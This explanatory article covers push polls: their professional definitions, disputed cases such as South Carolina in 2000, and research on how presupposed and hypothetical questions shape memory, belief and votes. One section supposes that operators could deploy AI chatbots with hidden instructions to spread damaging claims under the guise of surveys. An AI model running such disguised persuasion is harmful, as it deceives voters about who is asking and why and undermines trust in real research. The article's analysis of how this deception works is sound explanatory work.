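# Push polls and AI: persuasion disguised as questions, and whether it can be detected

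## What is a push poll, and how does it differ from a real survey?

A push poll is a persuasion campaign disguised as an opinion survey. Callers or recorded voices posing as researchers contact many voters and ask questions that contain a damaging claim about a candidate. Nobody analyzes the answers, because the purpose is to spread the claim. The practice is best known from American elections, where campaigns and their allies have mostly run it by telephone. The professional bodies of both pollsters and political consultants condemn it. In August 2026, after a scandal over fabricated polls from a company called Median Strategies, the head of the research industry's trade body named push polls as a deception that still turns up from time to time, according to Research Live's *Insights Association calls for vigilance after fake US polls*.

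An invented example shows how close a push poll can come to real research. Nora Velden is running for mayor of an invented town. A pollster who only wants to know how voters see her might ask:

> Do you have a favorable or an unfavorable opinion of Nora Velden, or do you not know enough about her to say?

Her opponent's campaign wants to know something else, namely whether a particular attack would work, before it pays for advertisements. It hires a polling firm, and the firm puts this question to 600 randomly chosen voters:

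> If you learned that Nora Velden hid a report about lead in the town's drinking water, would you be more likely or less likely to vote for her?

This is a message test, a real survey that tries out campaign claims on a sample. The firm counts the answers, compares them with the answers to other charges, and advises its client. Now suppose the campaign has no interest in measuring anything. In the last week before the vote it pays a call center to ring 40,000 households, announce a short survey, and ask:

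> If you learned that Nora Velden hid a report about lead in the town's drinking water, would you be more likely or less likely to vote for her?

This is a push poll, even though its wording is the same as the real survey's. Both ask a hypothetical question that raises the possibility of a hidden report without asserting that there was one. They differ in what the caller does with the answer and how many people hear the question.

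### The professional definition

The standard definition comes from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body of American pollsters. Its 2007 statement, updated in 2015, describes push polls as telephone calls "disguised as research that aim to persuade large numbers of voters" and so sway an election rather than measure opinion. Push polls are objectionable because of the disguise. Campaigns may lawfully call voters to win them over, and the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) calls this a legitimate practice in its *Statement on Push Polling*, as long as the caller is honest about it. Pollsters who subscribe to AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) promise not to engage in selling, fundraising or political campaigning "under the guise of conducting research".

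Nobody can observe a caller's purpose directly, so AAPOR lists outward signs of it. Four are for the person who takes the call and three are for journalists and survey professionals, and a separate list gives the marks of a message test. The Insights Association, the trade body mentioned above, publishes a similar grid, which adds that push pollers ask no demographic questions. Put together, the signs look like this:

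| | Push poll | Message test | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | One or a few | More than a few | Respondent |
| Subject | A single candidate or issue | Usually several candidates, or both sides of an issue | Respondent |
| Tone | Uniformly and strongly negative, sometimes uniformly positive | Can be as harsh as a campaign advertisement | Respondent |
| Caller's identity | No name or a phony one, and evasive answers | Call center named at the start, though often not the client | Respondent, in part |
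| Demographic questions | None | Age, education, party and so on, usually near the end | Respondent |
| Choice of people | Not a random sample | Random sample of voters | Someone with the calling records |
| Number of people | Very large, sometimes many thousands | Typically 400 to 1,500 interviews | Someone with the calling records |

Only the row on tone concerns wording, and the two columns overlap there. AAPOR accepts that a message test may have to state a charge in strongly political language, because voters would encounter it that way in an advertisement. The other rows concern the length and make-up of the interview, the honesty of the introduction, and the scale of the operation. A recording of a single call would be enough to check several of these, but it would not show how many other people got the same call or how the caller chose them, which are the facts that bear most directly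 on the call's purpose. AAPOR warns that its criteria have exceptions and urges reporters to investigate.

Brevity is the first sign of a push poll that a respondent notices. The AAPC put a typical push-poll call at 30 to 60 seconds, against five minutes for the shortest real interview and more than 30 for a long one. Push polls are short because callers' time costs money. Kathy Frankovic, in *The Truth About Push Polls*, written in 2000 when she was director of surveys at CBS News, pointed out that no campaign would try to reach tens of thousands of voters with a 20-minute questionnaire. The political scientist Larry Sabato (1996), in *When Push Comes to Poll*, reported that one operator could complete 80 to 100 short calls an hour, at 45 cents to $1.30 each, so a quarter of a million calls cost between $112,000 and $325,000. If a machine could hold a long conversation for very little money,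 a campaign could afford to add the age and education questions and the polite introduction, and brevity would be a much less useful sign. AAPOR's rule would not change, since it applies the same standard to live callers and automated systems.

### The dispute over the term

People often use "push poll" for almost any survey with hostile questions. In 2017 Danica Roem, a Democratic candidate for the Virginia House of Delegates, complained of a "robo push poll" against her. Roll Call's *Please Don't Call It a Push Poll* traced the calls to a survey of 341 likely voters for a conservative group, the American Principles Project, which had published the questions and results. The interviewers asked about the president, the governor and the race before asking six questions about positions the group attributed to Roem. Turnout in her opponent's previous five races had ranged from about 10,000 to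 over 35,000, so 341 calls would have been a poor way to spread a message.

Stuart Rothenberg, an American political analyst, wants the term "push poll" abolished. *For the Thousandth Time*, his 2007 column in Inside Elections, argues that the term confuses telephone polls of 500 to 1,000 people with unrelated "advocacy calls" to tens of thousands. Pollsters use "push questions" in real surveys to measure which charges move voters, and Rothenberg guessed that somebody in the media had once confused these with advocacy calls. He worries that if people think every harsh question is a dirty trick, they will stop trusting surveys, and legislators will write laws that harm real research. The Insights Association prefers the term "deceptive persuasion calls" for similar reasons.

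The loose usage also appears in expert work. Sabato counted three kinds of push poll, the first being the ordinary message test, which he thought defensible as long as the claims were essentially true. He also described a large Democratic polling firm that placed 400 to 500 calls in each of several Virginia districts in 1993, many of them with highly misleading questions. The number of calls would make these surveys, but Sabato saw no reason to excuse their content.

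The journalist William Saletan went further in *Push Me, Poll You* (2000) and called the distinction a sham. He argued that a campaign tests an attack message on 300 people so that it can later push everyone else with it on television. He still thought push polls were worse because they are more dishonest.

Saletan is right about the motive, since campaigns pay for message tests to win votes. But message tests still differ from push polls in two ways that the narrow definition captures. A message test's few hundred interviews cannot shift a large election by themselves, while a push poll's tens of thousands of calls might. Message testers are also telling the truth when they say they are doing research, and any advertisement that comes out of the test reaches voters as an advertisement, open to rebuttal.

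This distinction does not address whether the claim is true. For Rothenberg, a question put to a small sample can be legitimate research even if it contains incorrect information. AAPOR is stricter. It asks whether any survey, including a message test, contains false or misleading statements and whether it treats respondents fairly. According to Frankovic, AAPOR once censured a pollster who got the facts wrong in his questionnaire. A former campaign pollster writing in HuffPost thought reporters should spend less time on the label and more on checking the charges. That seems sensible, though a fake survey can also contain a true claim and still deceive respondents about who is calling and why.

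### Two famous cases

Histories of push polling often begin with Richard Nixon's first campaign, in 1946, when he unseated the California congressman Jerry Voorhis with 56 percent of the vote. Sabato relates that Democratic voters in the district reported anonymous calls in which a self-described friend asked, "Did you know that Jerry Voorhis is a Communist?" and hung up. Voorhis himself spoke of such calls in 1958, but the evidence linking them to Nixon is much weaker. Sabato concedes that nobody produced firsthand evidence of that link, then mentions a woman who came forward to say that she had made $9 a day in a Nixon phone bank where the calls took place. Voorhis's biographer Paul Bullock instead wrote that an admirer of Voorhis had told him her niece worked there, and that the niece had died before he wrote his book. Even if every detail is accurate, the calls fit the definition badly,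 because the caller claimed to be a friend and didn't pretend to be conducting a survey.

The second case is the South Carolina Republican primary of February 2000, between George W. Bush and John McCain. In the best-known version, callers posing as pollsters asked voters whether they would be more or less likely to support McCain if they knew that he "had fathered an illegitimate black child". McCain had no such child. He and his wife had adopted a daughter, Bridget, from Bangladesh.

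Part of the story is well documented. The Bush campaign paid for a survey with hostile questions about McCain and released the script. One question, which Frankovic reproduced, contrasted his attacks on campaign finance with his own fundraising and his flights on corporate jets. The campaign said the pollsters completed 300 interviews. McCain accused Bush of push polling after a woman at a rally said that a caller had told her 14-year-old son that McCain was a cheat, a liar and a fraud. For the Los Angeles Times article *No Clear Signs Back Up McCain’s Claims of Bush ‘Push Poll’*, reporters asked McCain's staff for the names of voters who had complained and got six. They reached three, of whom two had heard the questions in the released script and one had heard nothing negative. The reporters judged that the wording was slanted and in places distorted McCain's record, but they found no clear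 sign of mass calling. Their article does not mention the question about a child.

Other accounts from the same days suggest there were calls beyond that survey. A Republican consultant told Salon (2000) of organized calls about Cindy McCain's drug addiction and about McCain's leaving his first wife. The Christian Science Monitor's editorial *In-Your-Ear Politics* described mounting anecdotal evidence of smear calls, while the Bush campaign denied any push polling. The strongest testimony for a large operation comes from Dick Bennett of the polling firm American Research Group. He told Vanity Fair that the push polling was "blanket coverage" and had made it hard for his own firm to poll the race. Ballotpedia's *Push polling* repeats his remark beside the question about the child.

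No one has proven who was behind that question. *Dirty Tricks, South Carolina and John McCain*, published in The Nation in 2008, stated as fact that Bush's strategist Karl Rove had invented it. Rove denied any part in the rumor, according to Fox News' *Rove denies role in 2000 rumor about McCain's adopted daughter*. The rumor certainly circulated, and voters probably received smear calls of some kind. Claims about the number of calls, their exact wording and their sponsor rest largely on recollection and retelling.

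There is better proof in a less famous case. Before the 1996 Iowa caucuses, supporters of the Republican candidate Steve Forbes reported calls attacking him, some from people who said they were conducting a poll. The campaign of his rival Bob Dole denied everything. Reporters then found workers who had made calls for Dole at $6 an hour, as well as campaign records of more than $1 million in payments to a telemarketing firm. Sabato, who recounts the case, puts the total at 10,000 calls or more to Iowa alone. Two weeks after the caucuses, the Dole campaign admitted to negative phoning. Payroll, invoices and witnesses tied the calls to the campaign, which the text of the calls could not have done.

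### The same pattern with a machine as the questioner

A language model is a computer program that has learned the patterns of language from a very large body of text and can write replies to what a person types or says. An assistant is a general-purpose chatbot that a company builds on a language model and offers to the public, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Other organizations, such as shops, polling firms and political campaigns, can deploy the same models for their own purposes. An organization that does this is called an operator. It writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions about what role the model should play and what it should ask or avoid. Users normally do not see these instructions. Depending on the system prompt, the same model can help customers return a parcel or interview people about an election.

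AAPOR's code, as revised in 2026, requires researchers who use a chatbot for interviews to disclose its instructions along with their results, just as they must disclose a questionnaire. Someone who only pretends to do research has good reason to keep those instructions private, in which case voters have only the questions to judge by.

It is therefore unclear whether AI systems can produce the pattern of a push poll, in which large numbers of people pick up a claim from a questioner they take to be neutral. It is also unclear whether anyone could recognize that pattern from the outputs, since the two callers who asked about Nora Velden used identical words. Both questions matter only if a claim inside a question affects the person who hears it.

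## Why do people accept a claim hidden in a question?

A listener has to make sense of a question before answering it, and that can mean taking a claim on board. Suppose the caller in Nora Velden's town asked this:

> In your opinion, why did Nora Velden hide the report about lead in the town's drinking water?

The question makes sense only if there was a report and Velden hid it. Linguists call something a sentence takes for granted a presupposition, and they call the words and constructions that introduce one triggers. "Why" is a trigger because people ask why something happened only when they assume it did. The verbs "regret" and "stop" are also triggers. Unlike an ordinary claim, a presupposition remains when a speaker denies the sentence or turns it into a question. Someone who says "Velden regrets hiding the report" assumes that she hid it, and so does someone who says "Velden doesn't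 regret hiding the report" or asks whether she regrets it.

### How a presupposition becomes common ground

In the 1970s the philosopher Robert Stalnaker described conversation as resting on common ground, which is what the participants treat as known to all of them. When speakers assert something, they propose adding it to the common ground, and listeners can accept it or object. If they presuppose it instead, they act as if it were already there.

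People often accept something a speaker takes for granted even when it is new to them. If a colleague says she has to leave early because her brother's train gets in at five, people who never knew she had a brother add him to what they know about her and carry on without asking for proof. In 1979, the American philosopher David Lewis gave the name "accommodation" to this silent acceptance of a presupposition so that the conversation can go on.

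A voter who gets the call about Velden is in the same position as the colleagues. To make sense of the "why" question, she has to suppose that Velden hid a report. She knows nothing to the contrary, and the caller sounds like a researcher who has no reason to make things up. Challenging him would mean holding up a short call to dispute something he has only implied. So she goes along with it and tries to think of a motive, perhaps money or the coming election. Even if she answers that she has no idea, she and the caller are now both treating the hidden report as known. To avoid this, she would have to refuse the question and ask whether there was any such report.

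If someone later accuses the caller of spreading a lie, the caller can reply that he made no claim about Velden and only asked for an opinion. This defense is weak because, although he did not assert that she hid the report, he can't explain his question without admitting that he assumed she did.

### The hypothetical question

The hypothetical question that began "If you learned that Nora Velden hid a report" gives him better cover, because the word "if" leaves the matter open. The caller could add "and I have no reason to think she did" without contradicting himself, which he could not do after asking why she hid it. (The verb "learn" muddies this slightly. People normally say that someone learned a thing only when the thing is true, so some listeners may hear a hint of fact even after "if".)

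Listeners can still infer the charge from this question, and the philosopher Paul Grice explained how. He treated conversation as a cooperative activity in which people expect one another to follow certain rules, or maxims. These include not saying things one lacks evidence for (the maxim of quality) and being relevant. Grice used the term "implicature" for an unstated conclusion that listeners draw by assuming the speaker is following the maxims.

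Grice framed the maxim of quality for statements. In *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, the psychologists Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982) extended it to leading questions, which are worded to suggest an answer or a belief. They argued that listeners assume the speaker has evidence for the question's premise. For the hypothetical question, relevance probably matters as much. The caller could have asked about many other misdeeds, but he picked a report about lead in the water. The voter may well conclude that the report has some truth to it, even though the caller can truthfully say that he never claimed it.

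Neither account shows what the voter believes afterward, because people can go along with an assumption during a phone call and drop it when they hang up.

### What people remember a week later

In *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (1975), the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus tested whether presuppositions last longer than that. In four experiments she showed short films to a total of 490 people, asked them questions immediately afterward, and later asked what they had seen. In one experiment, 150 students watched a video of a car accident. Loftus asked half of them how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn" on a country road, although the video showed no barn. She asked the other half the same question without mentioning a barn. A week later, 17.3 percent of the students whose question had mentioned the barn said they had seen one, compared with 2.7 percent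 of the others.

Any mention of a barn might have stuck in their minds and had the same effect. Loftus tested this with another 150 students, who watched a film shot from inside a car that hits a baby carriage. One group answered questions that presupposed things missing from the film, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" A second group answered direct questions about the same things, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" A control group answered only unrelated questions. A week later, all three groups answered the direct questions. The table gives the percentage in each group of 50 who wrongly said yes.

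| Item not in the film | No earlier question | Earlier direct question | Earlier presupposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 6 | 12 | 26 |
| Truck at the beginning | 0 | 8 | 22 |
| Center line on the country road | 8 | 14 | 26 |
| Woman pushing the carriage | 26 | 36 | 54 |
| Barn | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| Average | 8.4 | 15.6 | 29.2 |

Presuppositions led to almost twice as many false reports as direct questions did. Direct questions also seem to have had some effect, but the difference from the control group was small enough to be due to chance.

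Loftus showed 40 students a film of eight demonstrators disrupting a class, then asked some about the leader of "the four demonstrators" and others about the leader of "the twelve". A week later the first group remembered an average of 6.40 demonstrators and the second 8.85. Only a tenth of each group gave the exact number from the question, and the gap remained when Loftus left those students out. Most of the others seem to have blended the suggested number with what they saw rather than just repeating it. In the remaining experiment the presupposition was true. When a question mentioned a car running a stop sign, 53 percent of students reported a few minutes later that they had seen the sign, compared with 35 percent when the question didn't mention it.

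These experiments were small and used students at one university, and more than four-fifths of those who read about the barn did not report seeing it. Psychologists later argued about whether such questions alter a memory or only fill a gap in it. That argument matters less for push polls, because most voters have no memory of their own about a lead report. This might make them easier to mislead than someone who has just watched a film. But a serious charge against a candidate is harder to accept without thinking than a barn beside a road. Researchers have since tried similar witness interviews with an AI chatbot asking the questions.

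### Judging a person from the questions

Swann and colleagues studied a situation closer to a push poll, since their subjects formed an opinion of a person they had never met. The researchers recorded interviews between pairs of students. Some questions were meant to elicit signs that the respondent was outgoing, such as what she would do to liven up a party. Others were meant to elicit signs of shyness, such as a time when she felt left out of a group. The researchers then played the tapes to 155 male students, who heard only the questions, only the answers, or both. These listeners rated the respondent from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning more extroverted.

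The students who heard only questions resemble push-poll respondents, because a voter on the phone hears nothing from Velden herself. These students knew nothing else about the woman being interviewed, and they gave her an average rating of 3.77 when the questions were about shyness and 4.98 when the questions were about being outgoing. A control group that heard no tape, and knew only facts such as her hometown and her major, gave her 4.40.

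The listeners also knew that the questions were slanted. They rated the bias at 5.24 out of 7 and expected her answers to reveal more about the questions than about her, but they still drew conclusions about her. Those who saw the most bias tended to draw the most extreme conclusions (a correlation of 0.41 among 38 people). Swann and colleagues inferred that the listeners had taken the slant as a sign that the interviewer knew something about her. If that is right, a voter can notice that a question is loaded and still think worse of Velden because of it.

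The result also fits *Incrimination Through Innuendo*, an earlier study of newspaper headlines that Wegner and three colleagues published in 1981. They compared headlines that asked an incriminating question with headlines that denied the charge. Swann and colleagues illustrate the two forms with the invented examples "Did Maxwell strike his teacher?" and "Maxwell did not strike his teacher". Readers tended to infer guilt from both kinds of headline. Questions damaged a person's reputation, though less than outright accusations did.

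### Does it matter who is asking?

If listeners believe the claim in a question because they think the speaker had grounds for it, they should stop believing it when they learn that he had none. Swann and colleagues tested this with 198 more students, telling half of them that the interviewer had never met the respondent and had drawn the questions at random from a fishbowl. Among students who heard only the questions, those not told this gave the respondent an average rating of 3.74 after questions about shyness and 5.05 after questions about being outgoing. Those who were told gave her 4.12 and 4.10, so the effect disappeared.

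Students who heard the answers were still misled, even when they knew the questions had been drawn at random from a fishbowl. Respondents usually play along with a leading question by finding something in their past that fits it, and listeners then judge them by what they said. Swann and colleagues reexamined 40 interviews from an older study and found that respondents had accepted the premise of a leading question 97 percent of the time, whether or not it fit them.

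Part of Swann and colleagues' explanation was that listeners would assume the interviewer already knew the respondent. But of the 99 students who heard nothing about a fishbowl, 59 said the interviewer knew nothing about her. Only 29 of them thought the interviewer had picked the questions at random. Listeners may not need to believe that a questioner has inside knowledge, as long as they think the questions were chosen for a reason. This would help a push poller, since people expect pollsters to choose their questions carefully but not to know the candidates personally.

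Dodd and Bradshaw (1980), in *Leading Questions and Memory*, varied the questioner's motive. They objected that experiments like Loftus's present presuppositions "as though they come from heaven", whereas in real life people consider who is talking and what that person wants. They showed 106 students slides of a car accident and gave them a questionnaire. Some questionnaires presupposed four things that were not in the slides, such as bushes on a street corner. Half of these had a note at the top saying that the lawyer for the driver who caused the accident had written the questions.

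Two days later, students who had answered the misleading questions without the note reported seeing an average of 0.94 of the four false items, compared with 0.54 for those who had read the note. A control group, whose questions had not mentioned the items, reported 0.43, so the note removed about four-fifths of the effect. Dodd and Bradshaw then repeated the test with 111 high school students, this time putting three false details into a witness statement. Students remembered an average of 1.11 false details when the statement came from a bystander and 0.78 when it came from the driver at fault. The control group, whose statement left the details out, remembered 0.58.

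However, the note didn't just name a source but also told the students to "consider the source of these questions", which is close to a warning. A voter who only hears a campaign's name at the start of a call might be less careful.

Still, the experiment suggests why push polls are disguised as surveys. A caller who says he works for Velden's opponent gives the voter the same kind of reason for doubt that the lawyer's name gave the students, and claiming to conduct a survey removes that reason. This is an inference from car accidents to politics, because neither experiment involved a pollster or a candidate. There is also some evidence against it. In Wegner and colleagues' work on innuendo, incriminating questions left a bad impression even when the source had little credibility. The results may differ because readers think a disreputable newspaper could have heard something, while a lawyer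 who wasn't at the scene has no way of knowing about the bushes.

The disguise could even work against the caller. Voters who know that campaigns use surveys to test attacks may assume that a hypothetical question has no evidence behind it, much as Swann's students did with the questions from the fishbowl. But probably few voters know that campaigns do this.

### Newer and larger tests

The experiments by Loftus, Swann and colleagues, and Dodd and Bradshaw are more than 40 years old, and most compared groups of 16 to 50 students. Recent studies are larger, and their results are mixed.

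The study closest to an actual survey is *Do Survey Questions Spread Conspiracy Beliefs?*, by the political scientists Clifford and Sullivan (2023). They worried that asking about conspiracy theories in surveys might spread them. In August 2021 they recruited 1,303 people online, of whom 1,050 completed the last of four rounds. Each person in the main group answered one set of conspiracy questions in one early round, a second set in three early rounds, and a third only at the end. The topics included the theory that someone is withholding a cure for cancer. Some people saw the usual survey format, in which they agreed or disagreed with a conspiratorial explanation of an event. Others chose between that explanation and an ordinary one.

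People who answered a question once in the agree-disagree format were 3.2 percentage points more likely to believe the conspiracy a week later, compared with a baseline of 21 percent. Answering it three times raised belief by 3.5 points. The format with two explanations did not raise belief. Clifford and Sullivan calculated that if the 3.2-point increase holds elsewhere, an ordinary survey of 1,000 people with five such questions would create about 160 new conspiracy beliefs, even though the researchers running it did not intend to persuade anyone. Their earlier exploratory study found no effect, but it used few questions and an unusual measure of belief.

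An agree-disagree question states its claim openly and invites people to reject it, so presupposition can't explain this. Clifford and Sullivan point to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to find a claim more believable when they have encountered it before. A familiar claim is easier to recall and understand, and people may mistake that ease for truth. A hypothetical question about Velden could also work this way, even on a voter who draws no conclusion about why the caller asked.

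Lyons, Merola and Reifler (2018), in *Not Just Asking Questions*, tested the kind of insinuating question that commentators defend as "just asking questions". They gave 1,018 Americans a news article about the Zika virus in Brazil. One version stated outright a false theory that a company had spread the virus to profit from a vaccine. Another gave some suspicious-looking facts and quoted a politician who asked, "who benefits?" Compared with a plain article, the version with the question raised belief in the theory by 0.40 standard deviations, and the open accusation raised it by 0.76. The facts around the question may account for some of its effect.

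An insinuation about an election had no such effect. Lyons and Workman (2022), in *Explicit voter fraud conspiracy cues increase belief among co-partisans*, showed 2,111 people articles about an odd change in voting patterns. When an official in the article accused the other party of rigging voting machines, readers who disliked that party became more likely to believe it. When the official only pointed out the change and wondered why it had happened, beliefs stayed the same. Lyons and Workman warn that their hint was so faint that some readers may have missed it. The hypothetical question about Velden names the person and the misdeed, so a voter could hardly miss the charge. Still, the null result shows that raising a suspicion is sometimes not enough to change beliefs.

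### Taking the claim back

Implied false claims may be harder to correct than stated ones. In *The Continued Influence of Implied and Explicitly Stated Misinformation in News Reports*, the psychologists Rich and Zaragoza (2015) compared people who read a false accusation with people who read only a hint of it. In the first of their three experiments, described in Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation*, 357 students read bulletins about a jewelry theft from a couple's home. Some read that the couple's son may have taken the jewels, while others read only that he was paying off gambling debts. About half of each group then read that he had been away on business and couldn't have done it.

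The correction reduced suspicion of the son in both groups, but much less among the students who had inferred his guilt themselves. The difference remained in another experiment that gave readers a different explanation for the theft. It was also not because readers of the hint were less willing to believe the correction. Rich and Zaragoza suggested that people who piece a story together themselves form a richer version of it, which lasts longer or is harder to give up. Reynolds (2020), in *Why Does Misinformation Persist?*, still called this mechanism speculative.

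Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Some misinformation is more easily countered*, tested two new sets of bulletins on 115 people. They found the same pattern in a story about a warehouse fire but not in one about a van crash, where corrections worked well against both hints and open claims. The study was too small to settle much, with only 11 people in one of its eight groups. Even the fire result is uncertain, because readers who saw no correction mentioned the openly stated cause more often than the hinted one, so the correction had more mentions to remove.

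The larger experiment by Lyons and colleagues contradicted Rich and Zaragoza's finding that hints are harder to correct than open claims. A fact-check after the Zika article returned belief to the control group's level whether the article contained the politician's question or the open accusation. When people explained the outbreak in their own words, only the accusation still had some effect after the fact-check. It is therefore doubtful that hints are harder to correct in general. In all these studies, the experimenters also delivered the correction within minutes. The victim of a push poll may not find out about the calls for days, and she won't have a list of the people who got them.

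If Velden responds in public, she faces the problem that Wegner and colleagues found with denials, since the headline "Velden Did Not Hide Lead Report" would bring the charge to voters who never got a call. In an experiment by Clifford and Sullivan, people who had chosen between a conspiracy and an ordinary explanation were about 3.5 points more likely to reject the conspiracy a week later. Velden would therefore probably do better to explain what happened to the report, for instance that it came out two months late because the laboratory had to repeat its tests, than to say only that she didn't hide it.

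## Do such questions change how people vote?

A voter may suspect after a call that Nora Velden hid a report and still vote for her, perhaps because of her plans for the schools. Researchers therefore have to measure votes as well as beliefs to learn how much a push poll hurts a candidate. Psychologists and marketing researchers have done this in laboratories with questions much like the one about Velden, while political scientists have done it in real elections, but with ordinary campaign calls and visits.

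### Hypothetical questions in the laboratory

Fitzsimons and Shiv (2001), in *Nonconscious and Contaminative Effects of Hypothetical Questions on Subsequent Decision Making*, tested whether hypothetical questions affect people's later choices, including a vote in one experiment. Questions like those in push polls reduced the share of participants who voted for the targeted candidate, according to *Hypothetically Speaking, Beware* (2011), an article from Stanford GSB, where Shiv was a professor. Fitzsimons, Hutchinson and colleagues (2002), in *Non-Conscious Influences on Consumer Choice*, stressed that participants clearly knew the information was hypothetical.

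Fitzsimons and Shiv found that thinking more about an "if" question made its effect larger, even though such a question establishes nothing. This happened mainly when the hypothetical information was relevant to the choice. The finding makes some sense, since a voter who wonders how she would feel about a hidden lead report has to picture Velden hiding it. Long interviews with some participants suggested that they were unaware of the influence, and Fitzsimons and Shiv concluded that it would be quite difficult to counteract.

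They returned to the subject with two colleagues in *Wolves in sheep's clothing* (Moore, Neal and colleagues, 2012), which explained the effect by accessibility, or how easily a piece of knowledge comes to mind. The first of its six studies showed that a hypothetical question makes the positive or negative knowledge it refers to more accessible. For example, many people think politicians are corrupt but don't always have this in mind. A question about a bribe reminds them of it, and the belief then affects how they judge the politician. If this is right, a question can influence a voter by reminding her that politicians hide things, even if she doesn't conclude that the caller knows something about Velden.

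In the other five studies, Moore and colleagues found that the questions had more influence when they fitted what people already believed and when people thought about them more. They had less influence when people were aware of the effect, and also after a delay. A push poll should therefore do the most damage shortly before people vote.

Some figures journalists quoted from this research are weaker evidence than they look, because they record answers to hypothetical questions, not votes people cast afterward. Moore and colleagues asked one group whether learning that a politician had been convicted of taking a bribe would make them less likely to vote for that person. Medical News Today reported that 37 percent said it would. In another group, 83 percent said that learning the politician had refused a bribe would make them more likely to vote for that person. The two percentages are also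 hard to compare, since the groups answered different questions.

People are also poor judges of how information changes their minds. Graham and Coppock (2021) showed that survey questions asking people how their attitudes changed exaggerate the change, partly because respondents use them to say what they think of the candidate. Some Alabama voters told pollsters that accusations of sexual misconduct made them more likely to support Roy Moore, a Senate candidate. Graham and Coppock suggest they meant that they supported him anyway. Honest message tests have this problem too, so a firm that asks 600 people about Velden's report may badly misjudge how many votes the charge would lose her.

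### Can people correct for the question?

Moore and colleagues also ran a mock jury selection with people waiting for real jury duty. Some answered a questionnaire that asked whether, hypothetically, they could stay impartial if the defendant belonged to a gang. These people were more likely to find the defendant guilty than those whose questionnaire didn't mention a gang, and they recommended harsher sentences.

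The researchers warned another group that lawyers had written the questions and that jurors should not draw conclusions about the case from them. These jurors were less likely to convict than jurors who got no warning, according to the University of Alberta's *Hypothetically tweaking* (2011). The Stanford article reports the opposite result, with jurors convicting more often despite reading an instruction not to draw conclusions. The Alberta version is probably right, since the paper's own summary lists awareness among the things that weaken the effect.

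The 2012 findings are therefore more hopeful than those from 2001, when people seemed unable to protect themselves. Both could be true, because the 2001 participants knew that the questions were hypothetical but may not have known that such questions could sway them. The jurors were told who had written the questions and that they should not let the questions affect their verdict. Shiv said in interviews that people ignore a reminder that a question is hypothetical, but can correct their biases once they know what such questions do. Sarah Moore, the lead author, thought either reminder would help.

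Dodd and Bradshaw's experiment with the lawyer's note also suggests that knowing who is asking helps. A voter who mistakes a push poll for a real survey doesn't know who is asking, and if she thinks carefully about the question, she may end up more biased than someone who answers without thinking.

### What campaign contact does in real elections

In a field experiment, a campaign contacts a randomly chosen part of a list of voters, and researchers compare how those voters and the rest vote. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. The campaigns studied used mail, phone calls, home visits and advertisements. The table gives the average effect on support for a candidate or measure, with the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

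| Election and timing | Average effect (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

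The figure in the first row means that a campaign persuades about one voter in 800, which Kalla and Broockman treat as zero. In their own nine experiments, canvassers from a labor-backed group talked with voters at their doors, and the average effect was also zero. Rival campaigns can't have hidden a real effect by countering the messages, because they didn't know which voters the researchers had assigned to which group.

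Kalla and Broockman think party loyalty explains most of this. A campaign can tell voters something new or bring to mind something they already know. Close to a general election, most voters have already heard what they care to know, and they can use the party label to decide whom to support. According to Moore and colleagues, hypothetical questions also work by bringing something to mind. People in a laboratory have little to think about besides what a question has just raised, while voters in the last weeks of a campaign also have the news, the other side's advertisements and their own party to think about.

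The calls that volunteers made for Barack Obama's reelection campaign in early 2012 had a much larger effect. Nickerson, in *Persuasion and Persistence*, describes how the campaign paired similar voters in 19 states and chose one of each pair at random to receive a call. Volunteers tried about 345,000 numbers and completed 16 percent of the calls. A few days later, a polling firm unaware of the experiment surveyed both groups. Among people who stated a preference, 48.1 percent of the group chosen for calls supported Obama, compared with 46.0 percent of the others. Only 38 percent of those surveyed in the first group had spoken with a volunteer. If those conversations account for the whole difference, they raised support for Obama by about 5 points among the people who had them.

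About 80 percent of that gain seemed to remain six to ten weeks later, although this estimate is very uncertain. By 12 weeks Nickerson could find no effect. The calls were made in January and February, nine months before the vote, so the result fits Kalla and Broockman's pattern of early persuasion that fades. Nickerson accepts that his experiment can't show that campaigns change votes on election day.

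The Obama callers mostly praised their own candidate. *Two Field Experiments Testing Negative Campaign Tactics* (Arceneaux and Nickerson, 2005) compared that approach with criticizing the opponent in the 2004 election. In Minnesota, a Democratic group called undecided young voters in the final week of the campaign. Callers either described the Democrats' solution to a problem the voter cared about or criticized the Republican administration's record on it. In a survey of 1,385 of these voters after the election, those who had heard the positive script were 0.8 points more likely to have voted for the Democrat, John Kerry. Those who had heard the criticism rated President Bush no lower.

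In Los Angeles, canvassers promoted two ballot measures. The negative message raised support for one of them, a change to a sentencing law, by about 13 points compared with no contact, but the difference between the negative and positive messages could easily have been due to chance. Neither message clearly helped the other measure. These comparisons cannot rule out a modest advantage for attacks, because the Minnesota survey could have missed a difference of four or five points and the Los Angeles survey reached only 359 people. The scripts also dealt with policy, and Arceneaux and Nickerson say they could not test the vicious personal attacks that push polls are notorious for.

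### Why primaries and unknown candidates are more exposed

In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so voters can't use the party label to choose among them. The calls against Steve Forbes in 1996 and John McCain in 2000 both came during contests for the Republican nomination. Kalla and Broockman argue that campaign contact can work in primaries and ballot measures even when the race is competitive, because voters have no party cue to rely on.

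The evidence of effects is fairly good for ballot measures but thinner for primaries than Kalla and Broockman suggest. They describe the effects in primaries as clear, but their average comes from only seven estimates and its confidence interval includes zero. One of the seven is for robocalls, which, like push polls, are cheap and easy to make in large numbers. The robocalls raised support by an estimated 0.40 points, but the true effect could well have been zero.

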